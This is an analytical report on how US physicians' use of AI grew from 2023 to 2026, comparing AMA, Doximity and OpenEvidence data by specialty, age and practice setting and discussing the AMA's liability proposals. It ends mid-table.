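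The AMA asked about physicians' influence again in 2026 but did not publish the result, so it is unclear whether physicians gained or lost influence as AI use grew rapidly after 2024.

The share of physicians who want a say in adopting AI tools has stayed about the same. In 2023, 50% wanted to be consulted and 36% wanted to be responsible, a total of 86%. In 2026, 55% wanted to be consulted and 30% wanted to be responsible, a total of 85%. The AMA didn't publish the number of physicians who answered in 2026, but if it was around 1,200 or more, the 5-point rise and the 6-point drop are both slightly larger than sampling error would explain.

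Practice owners are probably keener than employees to be in charge of such decisions, and they made up less of the sample in 2026. But that can explain only a small part of the fall unless the two groups differ enormously. Some physicians may also have found that running an AI project is a lot of work. Being consulted takes much less time, though it gives them influence only if the practice considers their views.

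### Training

In 2026 the AMA asked physicians for the first time how much AI training they had received, from sources ranging from medical school to AI companies. Of the 1,419 who answered, 73% had received some and 27% had received none. Employers were the most common source. The amount of training varied more with practice setting than with age.

The training has mostly been light. Of the 73% of physicians who had received any, only 11% said they had received "a lot" from any source, which is about 8% of all physicians who answered. The 73% could include doctors who had only a single session on how to use a note-writing tool.

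About 92% of physicians said they wanted more training. That figure probably overstates how many would attend a course, because few people object to training when nobody mentions the hours it will take. Among 1,262 physicians, who could choose several formats, 49% wanted AI training as part of their electronic health record training, 46% wanted it while doing their job, 25% wanted in-person continuing education, and 14% wanted training from AI companies.

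In 2023, 30% of physicians named courses, podcasts and conferences among the most helpful resources for evaluating or introducing AI tools. That share fell to 19% in 2026, while the share naming resources available at the point of care rose from 12% to 19%. The two surveys did not list identical options, but physicians seem to want help while they are using the tool.

Training also can't fully meet the conditions physicians rated highest. Although a course can teach a doctor to check a summary against its sources, it can't show which lab results a program failed to load or settle who pays if the patient is harmed.

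### The AMA's liability proposals

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework to address that last problem. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported that it splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's legal losses. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, described it as building on the AMA's earlier guidance on how organizations should govern clinical AI.

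The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya's (2026) summary in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA also says that an organization that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

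Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use a program that recommends drug doses. The program misses a recent kidney test and recommends a dose that is plausible but too high. The doctor can't see which results the program used, prescribes the dose, and it injures the patient.

Under ordinary malpractice law, a patient who sues the doctor must show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury. The doctor can argue that relying on the program was reasonable, but may have to do so in court. The AMA's proposal would protect the doctor and make the developer, and possibly the hospital, responsible. The developer's insurance should provide the money to pay the patient.

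The protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. Developers often tell clinicians to review every output. If that instruction is part of the intended use, a developer could argue that any doctor who missed an error had not used the product as intended, and the rule would protect very few doctors. It would be worse if the instruction is not part of the intended use, because a doctor who approved an obviously dangerous dose without reading it might then be protected.

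### The risk to injured patients

The most serious objection to the AMA's plan is that patients could lose the right to sue the doctor without gaining a realistic claim against anyone else. Bettelheim described a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law had also protected the doctor, the family might have had nobody to hold responsible.

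NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from a malpractice insurance provider, lists several reasons such cases are hard to win. Developers may owe patients no legal duty when a human makes the final decision. Courts may not treat AI as a "product", and it is difficult to show that a safer design was available. Because a model's inner workings are hard to examine, a patient may also struggle to prove that a defect caused the wrong output.

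Whether software is a product matters because makers of defective products can face strict liability, where the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* says courts have been reluctant to apply product law to standalone software, particularly when it only informs or advises. Plaintiffs increasingly argue that courts should apply product law to this software.

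Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, was more hopeful about claims against developers. He told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, the gap for patients may shrink. Until it does, mandatory insurance won't help much, because an insurer generally pays only when the company it covers is liable. A law protecting doctors would be much easier to defend if it also gave patients a workable claim against developers.

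Protecting doctors from liability could also weaken their reason to check AI output. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360, a legal news service, that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to reduce the harm, which is a sensible test. In the dosing example, that is the developer or the hospital. But when a doctor asks a search tool about a treatment and can open the cited study, the doctor is often best placed to reduce the harm. A law that protects every physician who used a tool as intended might treat both cases the same way.

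Ehrenfeld was objecting to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards that, by Ehrenfeld's account, would make the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by how much the principles emphasized physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly. There is a strong case for sharing liability, but a weaker one for removing the physician's share.

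Physicians may also eventually face legal risk for not using AI. Medical Economics (2025) quoted the law professor David Simon, who thinks AI will very likely change the standard of care, gradually and in certain subspecialties. Once a tool is common and has been shown to be useful, a court may expect a reasonable doctor to use it. A law that protects doctors only when they rely on AI would then add to the pressure to adopt it.

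### Federal oversight

The AMA has also called for risk-based federal oversight of generative AI in medicine, meaning closer scrutiny where a mistake could do more harm. It described this as a way to protect patients while supporting innovation in medical devices.

Bettelheim noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but the agency regulates only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Many tools for writing notes or searching the literature may fall outside that definition, so new FDA rules could leave out some of the AI that physicians use most.

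AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring after a product reaches the market was physicians' second priority in the 2026 survey. The two positions could be compatible if the FDA concentrated its monitoring on the riskiest products, but the survey didn't ask physicians which products those are.

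## Differences by specialty, practice setting and career stage

None of the AMA's three reports gives the share of physicians using AI by specialty, practice setting or career stage, so they can't show which physicians took up AI fastest. The AMA did ask about all three characteristics in 2026. The published comparisons between groups come from several surveys, and nearly all of these comparisons cover a single date.

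| Groups compared | What they were asked about | Survey | Level or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed and private practice | Use of AI | AMA, 2024 | Level |
| Practice settings and ages | AI training | AMA, 2026 | Level |
| Primary care and specialists | Advantage of AI, relevance of tasks | AMA, 2023 | Level |
| Three specialty groups | Worry about their own skills | AMA, 2026 | Level |
| Early and late career | Worry about their own skills | AMA, 2026 | Level |
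| 15 specialties | Use of AI | Doximity, 2025–26 | Level, two periods combined |
| 15 specialties | Use of AI for two tasks | Doximity, 2025–26 | Change |
| Age groups | Use of AI | Doximity, 2025–26 | Level, two periods combined |

Comparing growth in AI use between groups requires results from at least two surveys. In 2024, for example, AI use was higher among employed physicians than in private practice, but that alone doesn't show whether the gap had narrowed or widened since 2023.

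### Employed physicians and private practice

The AMA has published one comparison of AI use between groups of physicians. In the 2024 survey, 72% of employed physicians and 64% of those in private practice used AI, according to *Ready for health AI?* (Robeznieks, 2025), an article on the AMA's website.

The 72% and 64% figures must include physicians who didn't know which AI tools their practice offers. Only 48% of the whole sample named a use that year, and any average of the two groups would be at least 64%. Some of the 8-point gap may therefore come from differences in how many physicians were unsure, since a doctor in a large health system probably knows less about what the organization has bought than a doctor in a practice of five.

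The rates for individual tasks are a useful check, because uncertain physicians don't count toward any of them.

| Task, 2024 | Employed | Private practice |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes, medical charts and visit notes | 21% | 22% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 19% |
| Translation | 16% | 13% |
| Research summaries | 15% | 12% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 14% | 11% |
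| Customer service chatbots for patients | 12% | 8% |
| Draft replies to patients | 10% | 9% |

The rates add up to 108% for employed physicians and 94% for private practice, so the employed group reported these tasks about 15% more often. If AI users in both groups used it for the same number of tasks on average, named use would differ by about 7 points. That estimate is probably too high, since the article picked out the tasks with the largest gaps, but it suggests that at least some of the difference was a difference in use.

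The largest gap, in customer service chatbots, is about the size of its margin of error. It may also reflect what employers had installed rather than what employed physicians used.

### Who counted as employed

The 2024 sample included 724 employed physicians and 307 practice owners. If those were the groups behind the 72% and the 64%, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be:

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 724 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 307) ≈ 0.063

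The gap would then be 8 points, which exceeds the margin of error of 6 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points.

The AMA seems to have grouped doctors by where they worked rather than by whether they were employees. According to Robeznieks, private practice meant solo practices and single-specialty or multispecialty groups. The employed group included hospitals, medical schools, faculty practices, urgent care, managed care and a few other settings. A salaried doctor at a private group would therefore count as private practice despite being an employee.

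The overall result supports this. If 724 physicians were at 72% and 307 at 64%, the other 152 respondents would have to be at only about 41% to bring the total down to 66%, which is possible but rather odd. If everyone instead belonged to one of the two groups, the employed group would make up about a quarter of the sample, or between an eighth and three-eighths after allowing for rounding. At a quarter, the margin of error on the 8-point gap would still be about 6 points, so the gap probably isn't due to chance under either definition.

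### Why employed physicians may use AI more

Margaret Lozovatsky of the AMA pointed to cost, saying that employers often pay for AI tools and bring them to their doctors, while private practices have to research the products and negotiate the contracts themselves. Keshni Ramnanan, chief medical officer of a private group with 30 physicians and 60 nurse practitioners, said that employed physicians usually have records systems with more AI built in, and that the group can't afford such systems.

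The AMA has some evidence that cost matters. In results Lozovatsky presented in June 2025, high implementation costs were the barrier to digital health tools that respondents named most often, at 63%. But the question covered digital health in general, and the slides don't split the answers by practice setting.

Cost also fits the task rates poorly. If it were the main obstacle, private practices should lag most in documentation, where AI scribes can be expensive. They were level with employed physicians there. (The category includes billing codes, so some private practices may have been using cheaper software for billing.)

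Another possible explanation is that employers switch AI on for everyone, though Lozovatsky thinks this is uncommon because organizations don't want to pay for expensive tools that nobody uses. Lozovatsky also reported that far more doctors opt in than opt out when they have the choice. In the 2024 survey, 74% of physicians said it was extremely or very important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools.

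Supplying a tool doesn't always lead physicians to use it. Only 10% of employed physicians used AI to draft replies to patients, compared with 9% in private practice. Lozovatsky had heard from many organizations that doctors often spent longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. Nurses and medical assistants liked the feature much more, but the AMA's surveys cover only physicians.

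Private practices may also use AI in ways the questionnaire doesn't cover. Ramnanan's group has tools for scheduling, billing and processing faxes. Billing codes were on the AMA's list of tasks, but scheduling and processing faxes didn't clearly match anything on it. A doctor whose practice used AI only for those two might have ticked "None of the above".

Another of the article's comparisons is misleading. The survey asked physicians how important various attributes of an AI tool were for adoption, and 57% of private practice physicians and 55% of employed ones rated "It is the standard of care" as important. Robeznieks wrote that they agreed with the statement, and Lozovatsky took this as a sign that physicians see AI becoming standard, but respondents were only saying that they would care whether a tool is the standard of care. The share hadn't grown either, since it was 59% for all physicians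 in 2023.

Lozovatsky expected the gap between the two groups to shrink as prices fell. That may have happened. Doctors' use of AI for research summaries has grown more than their use of it for any other task since 2024, and a doctor in any setting can get these summaries free from OpenEvidence. The AMA could check this with its 2026 data but doesn't appear to have published an update.

### Owners and employees in 2023

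The only comparison by employment for 2023 is about attitudes. In that survey, 66% of employed physicians and 62% of practice owners saw an advantage in AI for patient care. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the two groups may not have differed.

General attitudes to technology made a much bigger difference than whether physicians were owners or employees. Among physicians who said they adopt new technologies before most of their peers, 76% saw an advantage in AI, compared with 55% of everyone else. If use differs in a similar way, a survey with too many technology enthusiasts could distort the adoption rate more than one with too many employed physicians.

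### Training by practice setting

In 2026, the AMA published training rates for hospitals, group practices, solo practices, physicians under 35 and practicing physicians over 55. Four of the rates are between 71% and 79%, and the fifth is 55%. The lowest rate most likely belongs to solo practices, because the AMA says training varied more by setting than by age.

Solo practitioners made up 11% of the full sample. If they made up the same share of the 1,419 physicians who answered the training question, about 156 of them answered it. The margin of error on their 55% figure would then be about 8 points, and the gap between them and physicians in hospitals and group practices would be well outside sampling error.

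This gap makes sense when employers are the most common source of training, since a solo practitioner has no employer to provide it. It also fits Lozovatsky's point that doctors in private practice have to do more of the work themselves. But training is a poor measure of use, because a doctor can learn to use a search tool in a few minutes without help, or take a course and never open the software again.

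### Primary care and specialists

In August 2023, 66% of primary care physicians and 65% of specialists saw an advantage in AI for patient care. They differed more on which tasks were relevant to their practice. The AMA asked about relevance whether or not physicians used AI for the task.

| Task | Relevant, primary care | Relevant, specialists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of health risks | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
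| Insurance pre-authorization | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Draft replies to patients | 58% | 49% | 9 points |
| Customer service chatbots for patients | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| Analysis of data from wearable devices | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| Discharge instructions and care plans | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Visit documentation | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| Research summaries | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| Chart summaries | 67% | 64% | 3 points |
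| Translation | 66% | 66% | None |
| Assistive diagnosis | 58% | 59% | −1 point |
| Surgical simulations and guidance | 26% | 34% | −8 points |

The margin of error on these differences is between 5 and 6 points, so roughly the top five and the one for surgical simulations clearly exceed it. These differences fit the work of a family doctor, who follows the same patients for years, handles many messages and insurance requests, and has little use for help with surgery.

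These answers are weak evidence of which group adopted AI faster. Primary care physicians and specialists gave similar answers about the relevance of research summaries and chart summaries, the two tasks whose use rose most by 2026. Primary care physicians were furthest ahead of specialists in seeing risk prediction and pre-authorization as relevant, but the AMA hasn't published 2026 usage rates for either. Draft replies are the best candidate for faster growth in primary care, though relevance hasn't reliably predicted use in the past.

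For 2026, the only comparison by specialty is of physicians' concerns. Among primary care physicians, 34% were concerned about losing their own skills to AI (a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5), compared with 25% in medical specialties, 24% in surgical specialties and 28% of all physicians. If the 1,163 physicians who answered had the same mix of specialties as the full sample, the three groups had about 290, 175 and 150 members. Primary care's leads of 9 and 10 points would then barely exceed their margins of error, which are between 8 and 9 points.

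### Worry and use by career stage

The evidence for a difference in worry by career stage is stronger. In 2026, 35% of physicians with less than 10 years in practice were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. The AMA didn't publish the size of either group, but about 80 physicians in each would be enough for a 14-point gap to exceed sampling error, and both groups were very probably larger than that.

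Early-career physicians' greater worry about losing skills does not show that they use AI less. Worry could keep some doctors away from AI, but others may worry because they rely on it every day. Younger physicians also have more years ahead in which a lost skill would matter, while someone close to retirement may reasonably not care. In primary care, too, greater worry could accompany either more use or less.

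The AMA could settle this by comparing, within each career stage, the worries of physicians who name a use of AI with the worries of those who don't. Without that comparison, the best published evidence on which age groups and specialties use AI comes from another survey.

### Doximity's survey of 15 specialties

Doximity surveyed its physician members in March and April 2025 and again between November 2025 and January 2026. In total, 3,151 US physicians in 15 specialties completed the survey. The share using AI in their clinical practice rose from 47% in the first period to 63% in the second. Across both periods, 54% used AI and another 40% were interested in doing so.

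Doximity didn't report how many physicians answered in each period, but the combined 54% implies about 1,770 in the first and 1,380 in the second. With samples of that size, the 16-point rise has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

A change in the mix of specialties is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Neurology, the highest specialty, is only 18 points above dermatology, the lowest, so Doximity's respondents would have had to shift almost entirely from the lowest to the highest to produce the rise that way. A change in which physicians wanted to answer a survey about AI is harder to rule out.

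Daily use grew just as much, from about 30% to 47% of all respondents, while the share using AI less often stayed at about 16% or 17%. Among AI users, the share using it at least daily rose from 64% to 74%. Some occasional users presumably became daily users, and new occasional users replaced them.

Doximity has a commercial interest in physicians using AI, since its products include AI tools for clinical reference and literature search. Members could take part without having used AI or those products. The company says its members include over 85% of US physicians, so the makeup of the membership may be a smaller source of bias than which members respond. Doctors who regularly use Doximity's app are probably more comfortable with software than members who rarely open it.

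### Which specialties use AI most

Doximity's adoption rates by specialty are levels that combine both periods. TechTarget's *Survey* supplied the three lowest rates:

| Specialty | Using AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Neurology | 64% |
| Gastroenterology | 61% |
| Internal medicine | 60% |
| Family medicine | 58% |
| Cardiology | 58% |
| Oncology | 57% |
| Rheumatology, endocrinology, urology and pediatrics | Above 50% |
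| Psychiatry | 47% |
| Physical medicine and rehabilitation | 47% |
| Dermatology | 46% |

The exact order of the specialties means little. They averaged about 210 respondents each, so a difference of less than about 9 points between two of them could be sampling error. Neurology's lead is also doubtful because the web version of the report gives it 64%, but the PDF from Doximity gives 61%, the same as gastroenterology. The gap between the top few specialties and the bottom three is more believable.

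Combining the periods also adds some noise. Suppose a specialty matched the overall rate both times, at 47% and then 63%. Its combined rate would be about 52% if 30% of its respondents came from the second period, but about 57% if 60% did. Doximity hasn't published the numbers needed to correct for this.

These results show no clear divide between primary care and other doctors. Internal medicine and family medicine are near the top, but so are neurology and gastroenterology. This fits the AMA's 2023 finding that primary care physicians and specialists were about equally favorable toward AI.

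Among family physicians who use AI, 88% use it daily, compared with an average of 69% among all physicians who use it, and half use it several times a day. About 51% of all family physicians surveyed therefore used AI daily, compared with 37% of physicians overall. Neurology has the largest share of AI users but may have a smaller share of daily users than family medicine. If neurologists who use AI did so daily at the average rate, about 44% of all neurologists would be daily users.

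The survey also left out radiology, emergency medicine, anesthesiology, and obstetrics and gynecology, and urology is the only surgical specialty among the 15 it covered. Radiology is a serious omission because a survey that included radiologists might have a different specialty at the top. Lozovatsky told Robeznieks that AI has been the standard of care in certain specialties for years, and gave the example of algorithms that look for incidental findings on scans.

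### Change by specialty

Doximity charted change by specialty for only two tasks, literature search and ambient note-taking (AI scribes), and labeled the figures as estimates. According to TechTarget, neurologists and gastroenterologists led AI use for both tasks, while urologists, pediatricians and dermatologists were the least likely to use AI for either.

These rankings compare levels of use, so a specialty can rank high without its use having grown fast. They also cover only the two most common uses, which don't measure adoption as a whole. More than half of urologists and pediatricians used AI for something, though both specialties ranked near the bottom for those two uses. Some of these physicians may mainly have used it for other work, such as letters to insurers or educational material for patients.

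Pediatricians were also the most likely to name the accuracy and reliability of AI output as a concern (78%). But this was the top concern in every specialty, so it can't fully explain why pediatricians used AI less for these tasks. Usage records, such as the OpenEvidence queries described by Harvard Medical School, are another way to compare specialties, and they don't depend on who answers a survey.

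### Age and gender

AI use falls slowly with age until about 60, then much faster. EMARKETER's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* gave the rates for the two oldest groups in Doximity's survey.

| Age | Using AI, both periods combined |
|---|---|
| 30 and under | 61% |
| 30s and 40s | 57% |
| 50s | 55% |
| 60 to 69 | 46% |
| 70 and over | 29% |

Physicians in their 50s were only 6 percentage points behind the youngest group in AI use. Among those 60 and over, just 11% said they weren't interested in AI, so most nonusers in that age group seem to have been open to it. Some may have had less reason to learn a new system shortly before retiring.

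These age rates cover both periods, so the correct comparison is with the overall rate of 54%. EMARKETER put them next to the 63% from the second period and attributed both to a January 2026 survey of 3,151 physicians. Every age group would then be below the average for all ages, which is impossible. TechTarget also dated all 3,151 responses to the second period, which makes neurology look barely above average instead of 10 points above it.

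The youngest physicians in Doximity's survey used AI the most, and early-career physicians in the AMA's survey were the most worried about their own skills. Age isn't the same as career stage, but the two are close enough to compare these results. Young doctors may therefore both use AI more and worry more about their skills, although nobody has shown that the same individuals do both.

Men were more likely than women to use AI (57% vs. 49%). Interest was nearly identical, with 5% of each group reporting none. Differences in age and specialty could explain part of the gap in use, but Doximity hasn't published a comparison that adjusts for them.

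Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reported in August that more than 65% of physicians in a newer Doximity survey used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. In the winter survey, 98% of AI users used it at least weekly, or about 62% of all respondents. The two figures are close, but the surveys were worded differently, so the comparison is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

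### The table the AMA would have to publish

Respondents to the 2026 survey came from a range of specialties, practice settings and career stages, according to the AMA's article on the survey, by O'Reilly. The article gives no adoption rates for any of these groups, and the AMA does not seem to have published a breakdown since.

To show which groups increased their AI use fastest, the AMA would need to publish a table giving the number of physicians who answered in each group and wave, with separate figures for named use, uncertain responses and "None of the above". Headline figures alone wouldn't be enough, because a group could show no growth in them even if many of its doctors had learned what software they have and moved from "uncertain" to a named use.

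The groups would also need the same definitions in each survey. The AMA would have to decide whether pediatricians count as primary care, and whether a salaried doctor in a private group counts as employed. Leaving out the two tasks added in 2026 would help, as would showing results for finished questionnaires only, as in the earlier waves. A second table that splits specialties by setting could show whether hospital doctors, for example, use more AI because of their workplace or their specialty.

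The existing samples are large enough to compare growth between some groups of physicians. A difference in the growth of named use between primary care and all other physicians from 2023 to 2026 would be outside sampling error if it was larger than about 8 percentage points. The threshold is about 9 points for practice owners compared with everyone else from 2024 to 2026. It is much higher for small specialties. Psychiatry and behavioral health made up 8% of the 2026 sample, and if their share was similar in 2024, their growth would have to differ from that of other physicians by about 14 points. To detect a smaller difference, the AMA would need to survey more psychiatrists or group them with another specialty.

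## How the AMA figures compare with other measurements

Other measurements also show rapid growth in physicians' AI use, mostly after late 2024. They fit the AMA's named-use series better than its headline series. The levels of use they report vary more, partly because some count anyone who has ever tried AI at work and others count only daily users.

The three main ways to measure doctors' use of AI are surveys, usage records for individual tools, and information from employers. Surveys can cover every kind of AI, but they miss tools that doctors don't notice and may attract doctors who like AI. Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory, but each covers only one tool and leaves out doctors who never tried it. Employers know which tools they have bought and can often see who logs in, but they can't easily see which apps doctors use on their own phones.

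### The study of OpenEvidence queries

The largest study of usage records covers OpenEvidence, the search tool that probably drove much of the growth in research summaries. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published it in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covered January 2024 to June 2026, when verified clinicians in the US asked the tool about 271 million questions. Of the 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 were physicians. The number of people using the platform each month grew from 355 to 703,265.

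Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that doctors adopted electronic health records much more slowly, and only really took them up after government regulation. OpenEvidence is easier to adopt. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), ads from drug and device companies pay for the free service, and clinicians sign up with the NPI number the federal government issues to licensed providers.

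Jeannot (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?* that 90% of users return from one month to the next, and describes the platform as a daily work tool. The retention rate does not establish daily use, because a doctor who asks one question a month would also count as returning.

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most questions per month. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers, with a share of use 2.54 times their share of the workforce. For residents and fellows, the ratio was 1.84. Use was tilted toward younger physicians much more than in Doximity's survey, where AI use was only 6 points higher among the youngest physicians than among those in their 50s. Young doctors may use AI more heavily once they start, or they may prefer this tool.

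The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose and topic. About 52% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management accounted for 33% of physicians' questions and diagnosis for about 14%. Clinicians often asked about subjects outside their own field. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty and was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of patient. Many users are therefore asking about subjects where they are less able to spot a wrong answer.

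The mix of questions may be different on other tools. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026) describes an analysis of another medical reference tool in which roughly 40% of AI searches were about diagnoses. The two studies may have defined "diagnosis" differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in doctors' needs.

### Ties to the company

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The company also shared data for *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), another study that Jena helped design. The AMA journals, which include *JAMA*, have a licensing agreement with OpenEvidence.

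These ties matter less because the study did not try to judge whether the answers were right or helped patients. Still, a large user count is useful to a company that sells advertising, so it is somewhat reassuring that the study counted fewer physicians than the company does. In NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, OpenEvidence representatives said that roughly 650,000 US doctors, or almost two-thirds, actively use it. That is 17% more than all the physicians the study counted over two and a half years. The company may define "doctor" or "active" more broadly, or the researchers may have excluded some accounts.

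### Why a count of users is not a share of physicians

The 703,265 monthly users include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so dividing that figure by the number of US physicians would give far too high a rate. The count of 556,200 physicians is a better starting point, but it includes every physician who used the platform during the study period, even those who tried it only once in 2024. Some may be residents or doctors who no longer see patients, while the AMA asked physicians about their current practice.

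The published totals do put limits on physicians' monthly use. The study included 395,808 clinicians who were not physicians. If all of them were active in June 2026, at least 307,457 physicians must have been active as well:

703,265 − 395,808 = 307,457

At most 556,200 physicians, the number in the study, used OpenEvidence that month. The company's claims imply that there are about 1 million US physicians, so between 31% and 56% of them used it. If physicians made up the same share of monthly users as of all users, the figure would be about 41%.

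This is close to the AMA's finding that 39% of physicians used AI for research summaries in early 2026. The comparison is rough, because use of the tool was still growing between February and June and some physicians get their summaries elsewhere. But nothing in the records suggests that the AMA's figure for this task is greatly inflated.

These figures cast doubt on OpenEvidence's claims about daily use. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, repeats the company's estimate that 40% of physicians, or about 400,000, use the tool each day. In a July 2026 press release, OpenEvidence claimed that, on average, a majority of US physicians use it daily. With 1 million physicians, that would be more than 500,000. At least 90% of the physicians in the study would have to use the tool every day, which is very hard to believe.

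### What one tool's records miss

*Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared internet searches for OpenEvidence and two similar products, DynaMed AI and ClinicalKey AI, and found that OpenEvidence accounted for 98.7% of them. The comparison left out general chatbots, which many doctors also use.

Surveys differ on how many physicians use each AI tool. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* lists OpenEvidence as the top tool at 45%, with ChatGPT at 16%. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* puts ChatGPT at 83%, Google's Gemini at 50% and OpenEvidence at 36%.

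The question format probably explains much of this difference. The shares for the top five tools in the Fierce Healthcare article add up to about 71%, as they might if each physician named a main tool. The shares for the four tools in the EMARKETER article add up to 201%, so physicians must have been able to name several. A doctor who mostly uses OpenEvidence but sometimes asks ChatGPT to reword a letter could count only for OpenEvidence in the first survey and for both tools in the second. If the 83% is roughly right, OpenEvidence's records miss a lot of AI use.

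### What employers can report

Employers' figures on AI use are harder to compare, since each covers one organization. A New York Times story in the Miami Herald reports that a third of the 9,000 doctors at Mount Sinai in New York were regularly using OpenEvidence around the summer of 2025.

Mount Sinai's figure is lower than the 52% of respondents (28 of 54) who named OpenEvidence in the hospitalist survey at about the same time. The difference isn't surprising, because Mount Sinai's figure covers every kind of doctor and counts only "regular" use, while the hospitalist survey counted any use.

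Sales figures are even less informative about individual doctors. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reported that more than 190 organizations had bought Doximity's AI suite, up from 165 a quarter earlier. An organization with thousands of doctors counts once, no matter how many of them use the software.

### Other surveys of physicians

The hospitalist survey by Bagla and colleagues is peer-reviewed and, unlike the AMA surveys, has a published response rate. Of the 70 clinicians they invited, 54 answered (77%), and 36 of those used AI in their clinical work (67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 78%). Bagla and colleagues finished collecting answers in September 2025. A straight line between the AMA's last two surveys gives about 64% for named use and about 76% for the headline figure in that month. Both are inside the confidence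 interval, so the survey supports the general level but doesn't show which series is more accurate. Nine of the respondents weren't physicians.

Doximity sponsored the most recent physician survey, which Vaidya covered, and published the results on November 12, 2026. More than half of physicians said they use AI daily in their practice, up from about 30% of all respondents in Doximity's spring 2025 survey and 47% the following winter. Many used it to search the literature and make clinical decisions, although they worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees. Doximity also reported that few physicians have clear rules for using it.

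A survey of primary care doctors by Elation Health, which sells electronic records software to primary care practices, found much higher daily AI use. Daily use rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026, according to *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026).

Wolters Kluwer found that the share of doctors who never use AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to its article *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*. Part of this drop may come from a change in the question, because EMARKETER described the 43% as doctors who never use *generative* AI for work. A doctor who used only older kinds of AI, such as software that marks suspicious areas on scans, could have answered "never" to that question but not to a broader one.

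In Doximity's 2026 compensation survey, 66% of physicians reported using AI daily or weekly, as did 73% of those in their 30s, according to *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* in Becker's ASC Review.

The table compares these results with those in the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*. None of the surveys is federal, and most come from companies that sell AI products.

| Source | Date | Population | Question or measure | Result |
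|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | August 2023 | US physicians | Named use | 38% |
| AMA | November 2024 | US physicians | Named use | 48% |
| AMA | November 2024 | US physicians | Named use or uncertain | 66% |
| Doximity | March–April 2025 | Physician members, 15 specialties | Current use in practice | 47% |
| Doximity | March–April 2025 | Physician members, 15 specialties | Daily use | About 30% |
| EMARKETER, on Wolters Kluwer | 2025 | Doctors | Any use of generative AI for work | 57% |
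| EMARKETER, on Wolters Kluwer | 2025 | Doctors | Weekly use of generative AI for work | 38% |
| Yesil, on Elation Health | Mid-2025 | Primary care clinicians | Daily use | 45% |
| Bagla and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Hospitalists at one hospital | Use in clinical practice | 67% |
| Doximity | November 2025–January 2026 | Physician members, 15 specialties | Current use in practice | 63% |
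| Doximity | November 2025–January 2026 | Physician members, 15 specialties | Weekly use | About 62% |
| Doximity | November 2025–January 2026 | Physician members, 15 specialties | Daily use | About 47% |
| AMA | January–February 2026 | US physicians | Named use | 72% |
| AMA | January–February 2026 | US physicians | Named use or uncertain | 81% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 2026 | Doctors | Any use of AI at work | 91% |
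| Becker's ASC Review, on Doximity | 2026 | Physicians | Daily or weekly use | 66% |
| Nonalgorithmic, on OpenEvidence records | June 2026 | US physicians | Used this tool during the month | 31–56% (estimate) |
| Vaidya, on Doximity | Published November 2026 | Physicians | Daily use | More than half |
| Yesil, on Elation Health | Late 2026 | Primary care clinicians | Daily use | 75% |

### How much of the spread comes from wording

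The winter of 2025–26 is the best period for judging the effect of wording, because the AMA and Doximity surveyed physicians at nearly the same time. Their results range from 81% for the AMA's headline figure to 47% for daily use in Doximity's survey. That spread of 34 points breaks down as follows:

| Difference | Size |
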